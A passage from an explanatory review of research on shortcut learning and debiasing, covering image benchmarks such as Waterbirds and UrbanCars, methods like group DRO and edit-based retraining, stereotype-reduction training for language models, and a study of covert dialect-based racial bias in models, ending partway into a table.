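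Other examples are correctly labelled but difficult. Judging by figures from Liu and colleagues, JTT's error list for MNLI contained about 30% of the training set. Only 2.2% of the list came from the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, compared with 1.0% of all the training data. Some of the rest may reflect other shortcuts, but many were probably just hard. The list was more precise on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of it. It also contained waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut works. Removing these lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT's success on Waterbirds evidently depends partly on giving more weight to a rare class.

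Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, call the assumption that biases are easier to learn "tenuous" and define bias by its effect on how often a classifier is right. In their method, DebiAN, a "discoverer" network splits images with the same correct label into two groups so that the classifier recognises one group much more often than the other. The classifier then trains with weights meant to close the gap. The two networks take turns, so the discoverer can also find biases that appear late in training. It found that a gender classifier relied on how much hair was visible. This definition doesn't fully separate bias from difficulty either, since a gap between sharp and blurred photographs would also count as bias.

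These methods also require choosing how long to train the weak model and how much weight to give its errors. JTT needs held-out group labels for these choices. When Liu and colleagues used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and halved, to 40.6%, on the celebrity faces. Learning from Failure did even worse, at 44.1% and 24.4%. Few labels are enough, since JTT did as well with 119 labelled bird images as with the full held-out set, but choosing the labels requires knowing the shortcut. The criteria that Utama and colleagues used avoid this problem, as does Yin and colleagues' rule of training their layer-by-layer detectors for as long as accuracy stays above 98% of its peak.

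### Larger models

Evidence from large language models is less direct. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) applies the idea of a deliberately biased model to a small multimodal language model that answers questions about what would have happened in a video without some object, such as a yellow ball. For some questions the object is irrelevant, because the correct answer describes something that happened in the video anyway. The researchers train a bias model on these questions until it is good at ignoring the "without" condition, then use it to steer the main model away from that habit. The designers have to identify the shortcut before training, as with the earliest bias-only models.

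*Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) also works with multimodal language models but, like the adjustable power, varies the treatment by example. It trains one branch normally, one to resist misleading images and one to resist misleading text, and a learned router chooses among them. Another option is to ask a language model to list likely biases, but in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) the list missed an artificial shortcut pasted into the images.

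*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption itself. It breaks the weight changes made by fine-tuning into components, ordered by size, and deletes the smallest. This reduced reliance on shortcuts for every combination of model and dataset tested, lowered accuracy by less than two points, and required no labels or retraining. If the shortcut lies mainly in the small components, it is not the main thing fine-tuning teaches, although the model could still have learned a small component early. The method failed to separate the shortcut from the task when an inserted marker predicted the label perfectly, a condition under which the product of experts also failed. Deleting components then only moved the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

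## Images with several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds, like most image tests of debiasing, has one known shortcut, but ordinary photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that when training suppressed only one shortcut, networks often came to depend more on another.

### Cars with two clues

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images (for example, an alley for a sedan or a forest road for a truck). The object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95% of images. The background and object are independent given the type of car, so both match in 90.25%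 of images and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 training images.

An ordinary network reached 97.6% accuracy on new images with the same mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower where only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower where both were.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or a contact there. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Larger training sets reduced the problem but did not remove it. The watermark still raised the accuracy on cartons of CLIP, which is trained on captioned web images, by 12 to 16 points,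 probably because its training data also contain watermarked cartons.

### Suppressing one of the clues

Group DRO focuses training on the worst-off group by giving each group a weight that rises while its loss is high. If the designers label only the backgrounds in UrbanCars, there are four groups, one for each pairing of car type and background. The object still matches the car in 95% of the images in every group. Using the object therefore lowers the loss of all four groups, so the objective does not discourage it.

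Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method that needs less computation. They train a network normally, then refit only its last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. This relies on the network having already learned the right feature. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every image scored only 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

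The table shows how far accuracy on UrbanCars fell, in percentage points, when the clues misled.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last layer, background labels | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
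| Last layer, object labels | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last layer, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With labels for only one clue, both methods reduced reliance on that clue but increased reliance on the other. The effect was stronger with group DRO, which more than doubled the accuracy drop for the unlabelled clue. Labels for both clues reduced every accuracy drop, but group DRO's accuracy on the ordinary mix fell to 91.6%.

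Methods that use a weak model instead of labels had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice concentrates on the errors of a briefly trained model, so the clue it suppressed depended on when that model stopped training. The drops were 8.1 points for the background and 13.3 for the object after one pass, and 23.3 and 5.3 after two.

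The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Repainting the training images in other styles makes texture less informative, and this reduced reliance on texture. However, it also increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on the carton class from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so this increase amounts to three images. The drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark hardly changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9.

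### A regression with three clues

A small regression reproduces the effect. Suppose the label y has mean zero and variance 1, and the car's shape, the background and the object each equal y plus independent noise of variance 1. Least squares predicts y as a weighted sum of the three features, and gives them all the same weight w because they are equally informative.

At the best weights, the prediction has the same covariance with each feature as y does. The covariance of y with any feature is 1. A feature's covariance is 2 with itself and 1 with each of the others, so

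1 = w(2 + 1 + 1), which gives w = 1/4

A very strong penalty on the background would force its weight to zero. The condition for the other two then becomes

1 = w(2 + 1), which gives w = 1/3

Reliance on the car's shape has grown by a third, and so has reliance on the object.

For a car with y = 1, ignoring noise, a feature that matches the label is 1 and a misleading one is −1. If only the object misleads, the original prediction is (1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/4, which has the right sign. Without the background, it is (1 − 1)/3 = 0, no better than chance. If both the object and the background mislead, removing the background improves the prediction from −1/4 to 0. Group DRO with background labels produced the same pattern on UrbanCars, where the accuracy drop grew when the object misled and shrank when both did.

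The decision changes because the background no longer helps the car's shape outweigh the object. The larger weights don't cause the change, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a prediction's sign.

### Seven biases at once

Labelling a shortcut does not always help when images contain several. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, created images with a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other features, including the digit's colour, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells, each matched the digit in 70% of the training images. An ordinary network scored 42.0% on test images where none of the seven was informative. Group DRO, given labels for one feature at a time, averaged 27.2%. It relied somewhat less on the labelled feature but still relied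 heavily on the unlabelled ones.

Even with all seven features labelled, group DRO did worse than ordinary training. Each feature has ten possible values, so there are at least ten million groups, nearly all of them empty. On a set of questions about photographs, group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups and 10.8% with 115, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

Learning from Failure, which uses a biased second network and no bias labels, did best on the digits, at 56.6%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that research should focus on methods that don't need bias labels. The UrbanCars results count against this, because Learning from Failure increased the drop for a misleading object from 11.2 points to 18.4 on that dataset. The difference may come from how often all the clues are right. All seven are right in only about 8% of the digit images, so the rest each contain a counterexample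 to at least one shortcut, whereas both clues are right in 90% of UrbanCars images.

The network's design also affects which shortcuts it learns. The digit networks barely used the digit's position until Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply coordinates. The accuracy gap between digits in their usual position and digits elsewhere then rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points.

### A last layer for each shortcut

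Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters the training images in a different way for each known shortcut. On UrbanCars, it swaps backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. Some alterations interfere with each other (repainting an image can make a watermark stand out more), so the method gives each type of alteration its own last layer on top of shared features. Another classifier estimates which type of alteration a new image resembles, and this estimate is used to weight the last layers' outputs.

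On UrbanCars, this method reduced the drops to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, it cut the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 10 and reduced reliance on texture and background. A single last layer trained on all the altered images left the watermark's boost at 18 points. The method requires designers to know every shortcut in advance and have a way to alter it.

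### When the edits cover only some shortcuts

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses training on edited images more generally. An *edit*, such as replacing the background with a random one, changes a suspected shortcut and should leave the label correct. If training applies this edit to every image, the background no longer predicts the label, and Alavi calls it *covered*.

The theory covers linear classifiers whose features are independent of each other given the label. One feature is the core, which should decide the answer, and the rest are shortcuts. If a feature matches the label in a share u of the training images, its strength is

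s = ln(u / (1 − u))

With unlimited data, logistic regression classifies an image correctly if the following score is positive:

score = core's strength + strengths of matching uncovered shortcuts − strengths of misleading uncovered shortcuts

This assumes that the core is right in that image. Covered shortcuts drop out of the sum. In one of Alavi's examples, the core matches 80% of the training labels (strength 1.39), and shortcuts A, B and C match 95% (2.94), 88% (1.99) and 60% (0.41).

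| Misleading shortcuts | Score with no edits | A covered | A and B covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| A | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| B and C | 1.9 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Covering A makes the classifier fail on images where only B misleads, which it previously classified correctly because A outweighed B. In general, covering a matching shortcut causes such a failure when the score was positive but no larger than that shortcut's strength. Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups. It isn't always necessary to cover every shortcut. Here, covering A and B is enough because the core is stronger than C.

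In this model, covering A does not change the weights on B and C, so a wider gap for one shortcut does not prove that the network has learned to rely on it more.

### Testing the rule on photographs

Alavi added a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time to Waterbirds images, whose backgrounds matched it 95% of the time. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted with the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

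Another test used pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing shortcut use in transformers, had called the interaction between several shortcuts an open question. In Alavi's networks, their effects were almost additive. The effects of single misleading shortcuts explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when several were misleading at once. However, covering a further shortcut was predicted to have no effect on groups whose misleading shortcuts were already covered, and those groups lost 8.5 points of accuracy. In some images, the network had misread the animal and answered correctly only because other shortcuts matched the right label.

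Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), starts from a list of possible edits. It measures how much each edit changes the model's score, compared with harmless edits such as flipping the image, then retrains on those that matter and repeats. Measuring scores matters because a model can rely heavily on several redundant shortcuts and still give the same answer when one is changed. In a version with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer, because the others still favoured the original answer. A test that looked only for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight.

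The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on three standard datasets. Group DRO and last-layer retraining used labels for the shortcuts. "Exact edits" refers to PEEL using edits built from the separate parts of each composite image.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
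| Exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | not possible |
| AI-generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

Exact edits did best, but they require images made of separate parts, which ordinary photographs are not. With AI-generated edits, PEEL did worse than both group DRO and last-layer retraining. The comparison may also slightly favour PEEL, since Alavi did not tune the other methods individually.

PEEL can also retrain only the last layer. This reached 95.7% on the watermarked birds, where the network had already learned useful features from ImageNet. It reached only 19.0% on the cats and dogs, compared with 71.3% for full retraining, because that network had started from scratch and never learned to represent the animals well. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced a network's internal activations at a shortcut's location with those from the same image without the shortcut. This undid most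 of the shortcut's effect on the answer in early layers, but in late layers the shortcut's influence had spread too far for the replacement to work as well. They argue that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the output without removing the network's dependence on the shortcut.

### Edits that go wrong

Automatic editing needs a *validator*, usually another model, to check that the label is still correct after each edit. A *false accept* is an edit that changed the core but passed the check, such as one that turned a waterbird into a landbird but kept the "waterbird" label.

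In the example with shortcuts A, B and C, suppose that A and B are covered and a share δ of the edits are false accepts. The core then matches the label in 0.8(1 − δ) + 0.2δ = 0.8 − 0.6δ of the images. It has to stay more reliable than C, which matches the label in 60% of them, so δ must be below one third. Training can tolerate more false accepts when more shortcuts are covered. If C is covered too, the core only has to be more reliable than chance, and the limit on δ rises to one half.

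The tolerance can vanish if a model fits every training label perfectly. If an uncovered shortcut matches every label and one falsely accepted edit reverses the core feature, only the shortcut agrees with all the labels. Alavi proves that the classifier then ends up ignoring the core feature completely, provided the edited images are varied enough. In a simulation, one such edit among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Limiting the size of the weights prevents this, as does a single correct training image in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

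On the watermarked birds, 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Alavi had predicted that training would tolerate up to 10% false accepts with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but the actual limits were closer to 3% and 21%. Alavi later derived these lower figures by accounting for the rarer class making up only 21% of the birds.

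PEEL therefore audits 50 accepted edits of each type and drops the type if its error rate could plausibly exceed 15%. Without this audit, worst-group accuracy on the watermarked birds fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. The AI-generated edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of training images, but in tests only 14–43% of accepted edits changed the type of background.

### What can be guaranteed

Alavi also gives a guarantee that applies to any classifier, not just linear ones. Apart from allowances for sampling error, it is

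error on validly edited images ≤ ordinary error + c / (1 − δ)

Here c is the share of accepted edits that change the model's answer, and δ is the audit's upper limit on the false-accept rate. With several types of edit, the bound uses the largest value of the last term. For example, if the ordinary error is 2%, c is 3% and δ is 6%, the bound is 2% + 3%/0.94, or about 5.2%.

The guarantee holds only if the audit labels are correct and the test images were not used in training or in choosing the edits. The validator must also not favour some kinds of image over others. If the validator accepted edits only for images that the model already got wrong, the model could fail on every accepted edit while the bound stayed low. On the watermarked birds, the bound held but was loose, at 7.8–8.9% compared with a measured error of 1.6–1.8%.

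It does not cover combinations of edits, shortcuts that no edit changes, or shortcuts that reverse and start to predict the wrong label. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly criticises ordinary evaluations, which show that a model avoids the known shortcuts but not that it uses relevant features.

No method can close this gap from the training data alone. Suppose the data contain only a car's shape, its background and a label. When the shape and background point to different labels, any answer that is right if one of them should decide the label is wrong if the other should. A classifier's accuracy on such images if shape should decide and its accuracy if background should therefore add up to 100%. Someone has to specify which feature is the shortcut, through group labels, a balanced dataset or a choice of edits.

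A version of PEEL that proposes its own edits uses a language model to classify whether a feature belongs to the object or only to its context. On the celebrity faces, the language model classified blond hair as context, even though the task was to recognise blond hair.

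## Penalising stereotypes in language models

In a language model, a stereotype is a difference in probabilities. For example, a model may give "nurse" a higher probability after a sentence about a woman in a hospital than after the same sentence about a man. Training can use matched pairs of prompts to penalise this difference directly.

Stereotypes are still common in recent models. Every model tested in *StereoTales* (2026) produced harmful ones when writing freely, whatever its size. The stereotypes also varied with the language of the prompt, so tests in one language can miss harmful stereotypes that appear in another.

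### How StereoSet scores a model

Much of this research uses the benchmark *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020). Crowd workers in the United States wrote its sentences, each with three possible completions: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and something unrelated. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". In other items, the options are whole sentences that might come next. The 16,995 items cover gender, profession, race and religion.

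The *stereotype score* S is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The *coherence score* L is the percentage of comparisons in which it ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. The benchmark combines them as

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The open model Llama 3 8B has L = 94.1 and S = 67.7, so its combined score is 94.1 × 32.3 / 50, or about 60.8. If training brought S to 50 but reduced L to 80, the combined score would rise to 80, even though the model had become much worse at telling sense from nonsense.

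A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the items and the anti-stereotype in the other half has a stereotype score of 50, so that score doesn't show that a model has no stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) summarises other researchers' criticisms that StereoSet reflects the norms of English-speaking cultures when it was created, that some items contain spelling and grammar mistakes, and that some of its "stereotypes" may be harmless. CrowS-Pairs, another common benchmark, has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Its score works like StereoSet's stereotype score, but it has no measure of coherence.

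### Making predictions agree across groups

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, present a method called HEIMAT, which penalises a model when its next-word predictions depend on the group named in the prompt. HEIMAT starts from template sentences and records which group words the model finds most likely in them. It then gets the model to generate related words, and uses all of these to build sets of prompts that differ only in the group. If the n prompts in a set produce the next-word distributions p₁ to pₙ, with average p̄, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

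penalty = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

KL(p ‖ p̄) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / p̄(w))

The second sum covers every word w the model could produce. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose "nurse" and "doctor" are the only possible words. After a prompt about a woman, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and after the same prompt about a man, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 for each word, so each KL term is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19, and the penalty is also about 0.19. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 for the woman and 0.4 and 0.6 for the man, the penalty falls to about 0.02.

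The penalty is zero whenever the predictions agree, even if the model gives "nurse" a 90% probability for everyone. It would also be zero for a model whose predictions did not depend on the prompt, and the published loss has no term to protect language ability. Even so, BERT's average on a standard set of language tasks barely changed, going from 79.2 to 79.1. On StereoSet, BERT's stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 52.7 for gender and from 57.0 to 53.7 for race. Llama 2 started with stronger stereotypes and improved more, from 70.6 to 55.5 for gender and from 63.0 to 53.2 for race.

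Some differences between groups are also worth keeping. Lan and colleagues give the example that Christians are more likely than people of other religions to be in a church. A penalty that removed this difference would overcorrect. Because the prompts name the group, the penalty does not directly address covert bias, such as judging someone more harshly for writing in a particular dialect.

### Editing and unlearning

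Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, apply a similar penalty directly to StereoSet's sentences:

loss = KL(stereotype ‖ anti-stereotype) + KL(anti-stereotype ‖ stereotype) + λ × KL(before ‖ after)

The first two terms push the model to treat the two completions alike. The last term, weighted by λ, compares the model's predictions for the unrelated completion before and after the edit, so here λ sets how strongly training protects language ability rather than how strongly it penalises bias. Small "editor" networks learn to convert the gradient of the first two terms into changes to a few of the model's layers.

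BiasEdit lowered Llama 3 8B's stereotype score from 72.3 to 49.2 for gender, from 65.0 to 53.5 for race and from 60.9 to 51.1 for religion. Xu and colleagues report "little to no impact" on language ability, but coherence fell by 10 to 13 points. On three general tests, the model lost at most 5 points.

The editors also computed their weight changes from the test sentences. The scores therefore measure how well BiasEdit corrects stereotypes it is given, which is easier than correcting unfamiliar ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced the key words with synonyms, editing still helped in most cases, but it moved Mistral 7B's gender score from 48.2 to 58.2.

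Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, present BiasUnlearn, which trains a model to forget stereotypical sentences. Let r be the new probability of such a sentence divided by its original probability. The forgetting loss can then be written as

(2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when r = 1, and 0.19 once the sentence is a tenth as likely. The pressure to forget fades as r falls, which makes training more stable than simply maximising the model's error on those sentences.

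Two more terms protect the model by training it on anti-stereotypical sentences and penalising changes to its predictions on unrelated text. If the stereotype score for a category drops below 50 on held-out data, BiasUnlearn swaps that category's stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so that training pushes the score back up. Without the anti-stereotype term, GPT-2 Large's coherence was 57.7 after 1,000 steps, compared with 93.0 for the full method.

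Liu and colleagues compared several methods on StereoSet. The table shows the overall stereotype score and the change in coherence, in points.

| Method | Mistral 7B: stereotype | Mistral 7B: coherence | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | – | 67.7 | – |
| Ordinary training on anti-stereotypes | 47.6 | +1.7 | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 | −13.6 | 45.2 | −26.1 |
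| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

In these tests, BiasEdit reduced Llama 3's coherence about twice as much as in its developers' tests, and it reversed the bias in both models. Ordinary training on anti-stereotypes achieved much of the improvement without a special penalty. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher coherence scores from ordinary training as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark.

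Nadeem and colleagues deliberately provided no training set for StereoSet because they wanted to measure models that had not been fine-tuned on it. BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn both train on one part of StereoSet and test on another, so some of their success may come from learning the style of the test. But BiasUnlearn also brought Llama 3's CrowS-Pairs scores for gender, race and religion to within 2.4 points of 50, when they had been 9 to 24 points away, so the model must have learned something more general than the style of StereoSet.

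The weight changes also carried over to another version of the model. Adding those learned on the base version of Llama 3 8B to the chat version lowered the latter's stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8 and its coherence by about one point. Liu and colleagues conclude that models acquire these stereotypes in pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning does not remove them.

### Training on the worst-predicted sentences

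In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) adapt group DRO's focus on the worst-off group instead of comparing stereotypes with anti-stereotypes. Their method, RobustDebias, fine-tunes BERT and three related models to fill in a hidden group word, such as "dads", in sentences about different kinds of people. A second network sorts the sentences into groups, with extra weight for categories of bias that are rare in the data. The loss counts only the six largest errors in each group.

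After RobustDebias training on sentences about gender, race and religion, BERT's stereotype score was 52.3, compared with 59.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. Coherence was slightly higher, at 85.4 against 83.8. Standard group DRO, with each category of bias as a group, scored 59.8, so the improvement depended on RobustDebias's other changes. Adding a larger number of sentences about body type, age and ability raised RobustDebias's score to 56.5, still well below the 63.9 from ordinary fine-tuning.

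Gandhi and colleagues don't report how BERT scored before fine-tuning, but the figures from Lan and colleagues suggest it was also close to 60. The paper is inconsistent about whether its results come from one training run or an average of five, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

### Asking a model to recognise its own stereotypes

BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn need people to write the stereotypes down first. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether language models could recognise undesirable text themselves. They showed a model a passage, asked whether it contained a threat, for example, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The largest GPT-2 model was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the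 time. The test covered several kinds of toxic language, including attacks on someone's identity, but not stereotypes in general. The reference answers came from an automated classifier that makes errors too.

Schick and colleagues then used this ability to steer the model as it generated text. Their program computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once normally and once after a prefix stating that the text contains the undesirable quality. If the prefix raises a word's probability by d, the program multiplies the word's normal probability by e^(−λd), then rescales all the probabilities. With λ = 50, a word whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.06 has its normal probability cut to e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original value before rescaling.

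On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, a stronger setting of λ = 100 cut the share of GPT-2's continuations that human raters called toxic from 39% to 20%. On CrowS-Pairs, λ = 50 lowered the score of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 65.5 to 58.8. But all three models tested did worse on stereotypes about sexual orientation. Schick and colleagues suggest that the prefix fails when both sentences in a pair are discriminatory, as when one insults gay men and the other insults straight men.

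This method doesn't change any weights, and it has worked poorly on newer models. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it reduced Llama 3 8B's coherence by 36 points.

Two more methods use a model to find its own biases without retraining it. Chen, Luo and colleagues (*Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026) have the model reason from contrasting viewpoints, such as male, female and neutral, and revise its answer over several rounds. This reduced bias more than earlier prompting methods on two benchmarks. Lin, Li and colleagues (*Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, 2026) search for words that make the model most confident about a person's group. For gender in Llama 3.1, these words included "nurturing" and "cheerleader". They then find the neurons most responsible and fix those neurons' activations at a constant value.

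HEIMAT also trains the model on what such a search finds. But it relies on the model's predictions without having the model judge whether they are stereotypes, so its results don't show how well training on explicit judgements would work.

*StereoTales* gives a reason for caution about such training. Models' ratings of the harm in their own stereotypes had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, but the models systematically underrated harm in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overrated it for gender. A penalty based on these ratings would probably be too strong for gender and too weak for the others. Using another company's model as the judge would not solve this, because models from different companies misjudged harm in the same ways.

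### When reducing one stereotype strengthens another

Chand and colleagues tested whether reducing one category of stereotype affects the others. They applied four techniques to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, profession, race and religion in turn. They scored each of the 160 resulting interventions on all four categories, for 640 evaluations.

Only 20.6% of interventions significantly improved the combined score for the targeted category, while the score for other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations. Interventions against racial stereotypes, for example, lowered the combined score by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession. Chand and colleagues argue that models represent these categories in overlapping ways, so changing one affects the others.

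This is only indirect evidence about training penalties, because BiasEdit is the only technique that changes the models' weights. Of the other three, one adds instructions to the prompt, and two subtract a bias direction from the activations, much like the projections used on word embeddings. BiasEdit accounts for 40 of the 160 interventions, and the two headline percentages combine all four techniques.

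BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for each of the other techniques. This test was lenient because any decrease counted as a success, even one that went far below 50, so a technique with random effects would succeed about half the time. BiasEdit's effects also varied the most. In one run that greatly reduced an untargeted stereotype, coherence fell by more than 20%.

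Chand and colleagues may have underestimated what BiasEdit can do. They used StereoSet's whole-sentence items, whereas Xu and colleagues had designed BiasEdit for single-word completions. They also edited the second-to-last layer of every model, while Xu and colleagues chose the best-performing layers for each. Their religion score also rested on only 78 test items, so a few changed answers could move it a lot. The headline figures leave out any significant improvements in untargeted categories, so they don't show whether the side effects were harmful on balance.

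These results are consistent with the claims of little harm from Xu and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, because both teams trained on several categories together and didn't test whether penalising one bias makes another worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may change related biases together, such as those about race and religion.

HEIMAT provides more direct evidence. Lan and colleagues penalised only gender and racial stereotypes, then tested three English and two French models on the seven other categories in CrowS-Pairs. The side effects were more often helpful than harmful, with 26 of the 35 scores moving closer to 50 and nine moving further away. BERT's score for religion went from 71.4 to 43.8, a smaller bias in the opposite direction, while its score for age rose from 55.2 to 63.2. In one French model, the score for disability rose from 62.1 to 77.3. Some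 of these changes may be noise, since the benchmark divides its 1,508 pairs among nine categories.

BiasUnlearn reduces the risk by checking every category in its data during training. In all four base models tested, it brought the scores for gender, profession, race and religion to within five points of 50. It has no such check for age or disability, which StereoSet doesn't cover.

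## Safety training and covert racial bias

StereoSet's sentences name the group they stereotype, but text can also reveal a writer's race through dialect. *Overt bias* appears when a prompt names a group, and *covert bias* when it only hints at one. Developers train chatbots on human judgements of their output to try to prevent offensive answers. This training has reduced overt racial bias much more reliably than covert bias.

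### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to an adjective x:

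score(x) = average of log [P(x after African American English) / P(x after Standard American English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who use different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar.

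The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results describe older models.

The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which American students chose words to describe ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English, and among the five that students chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any the surveys had recorded, based on how favourable people consider each adjective. When the prompts named race instead, the stereotypes of four of the five models were more positive than those in any survey.

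The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of the association explained only about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. For instance, the models also associated the dialect strongly with singers and musicians.

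In simulated trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. For defendants described in the prompt as having committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so these figures isolate the effect of dialect but don't predict what a model would do with real evidence.

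Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models react badly to any dialect, using Appalachian English, and to any departure from standard spelling and grammar, using artificially altered text. They concluded that neither reaction adequately explained the covert racial bias.

### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2. It also shows how much more strongly the models associated African Americans, or their dialect, with the stereotypes of 1933 than with other adjectives.

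| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
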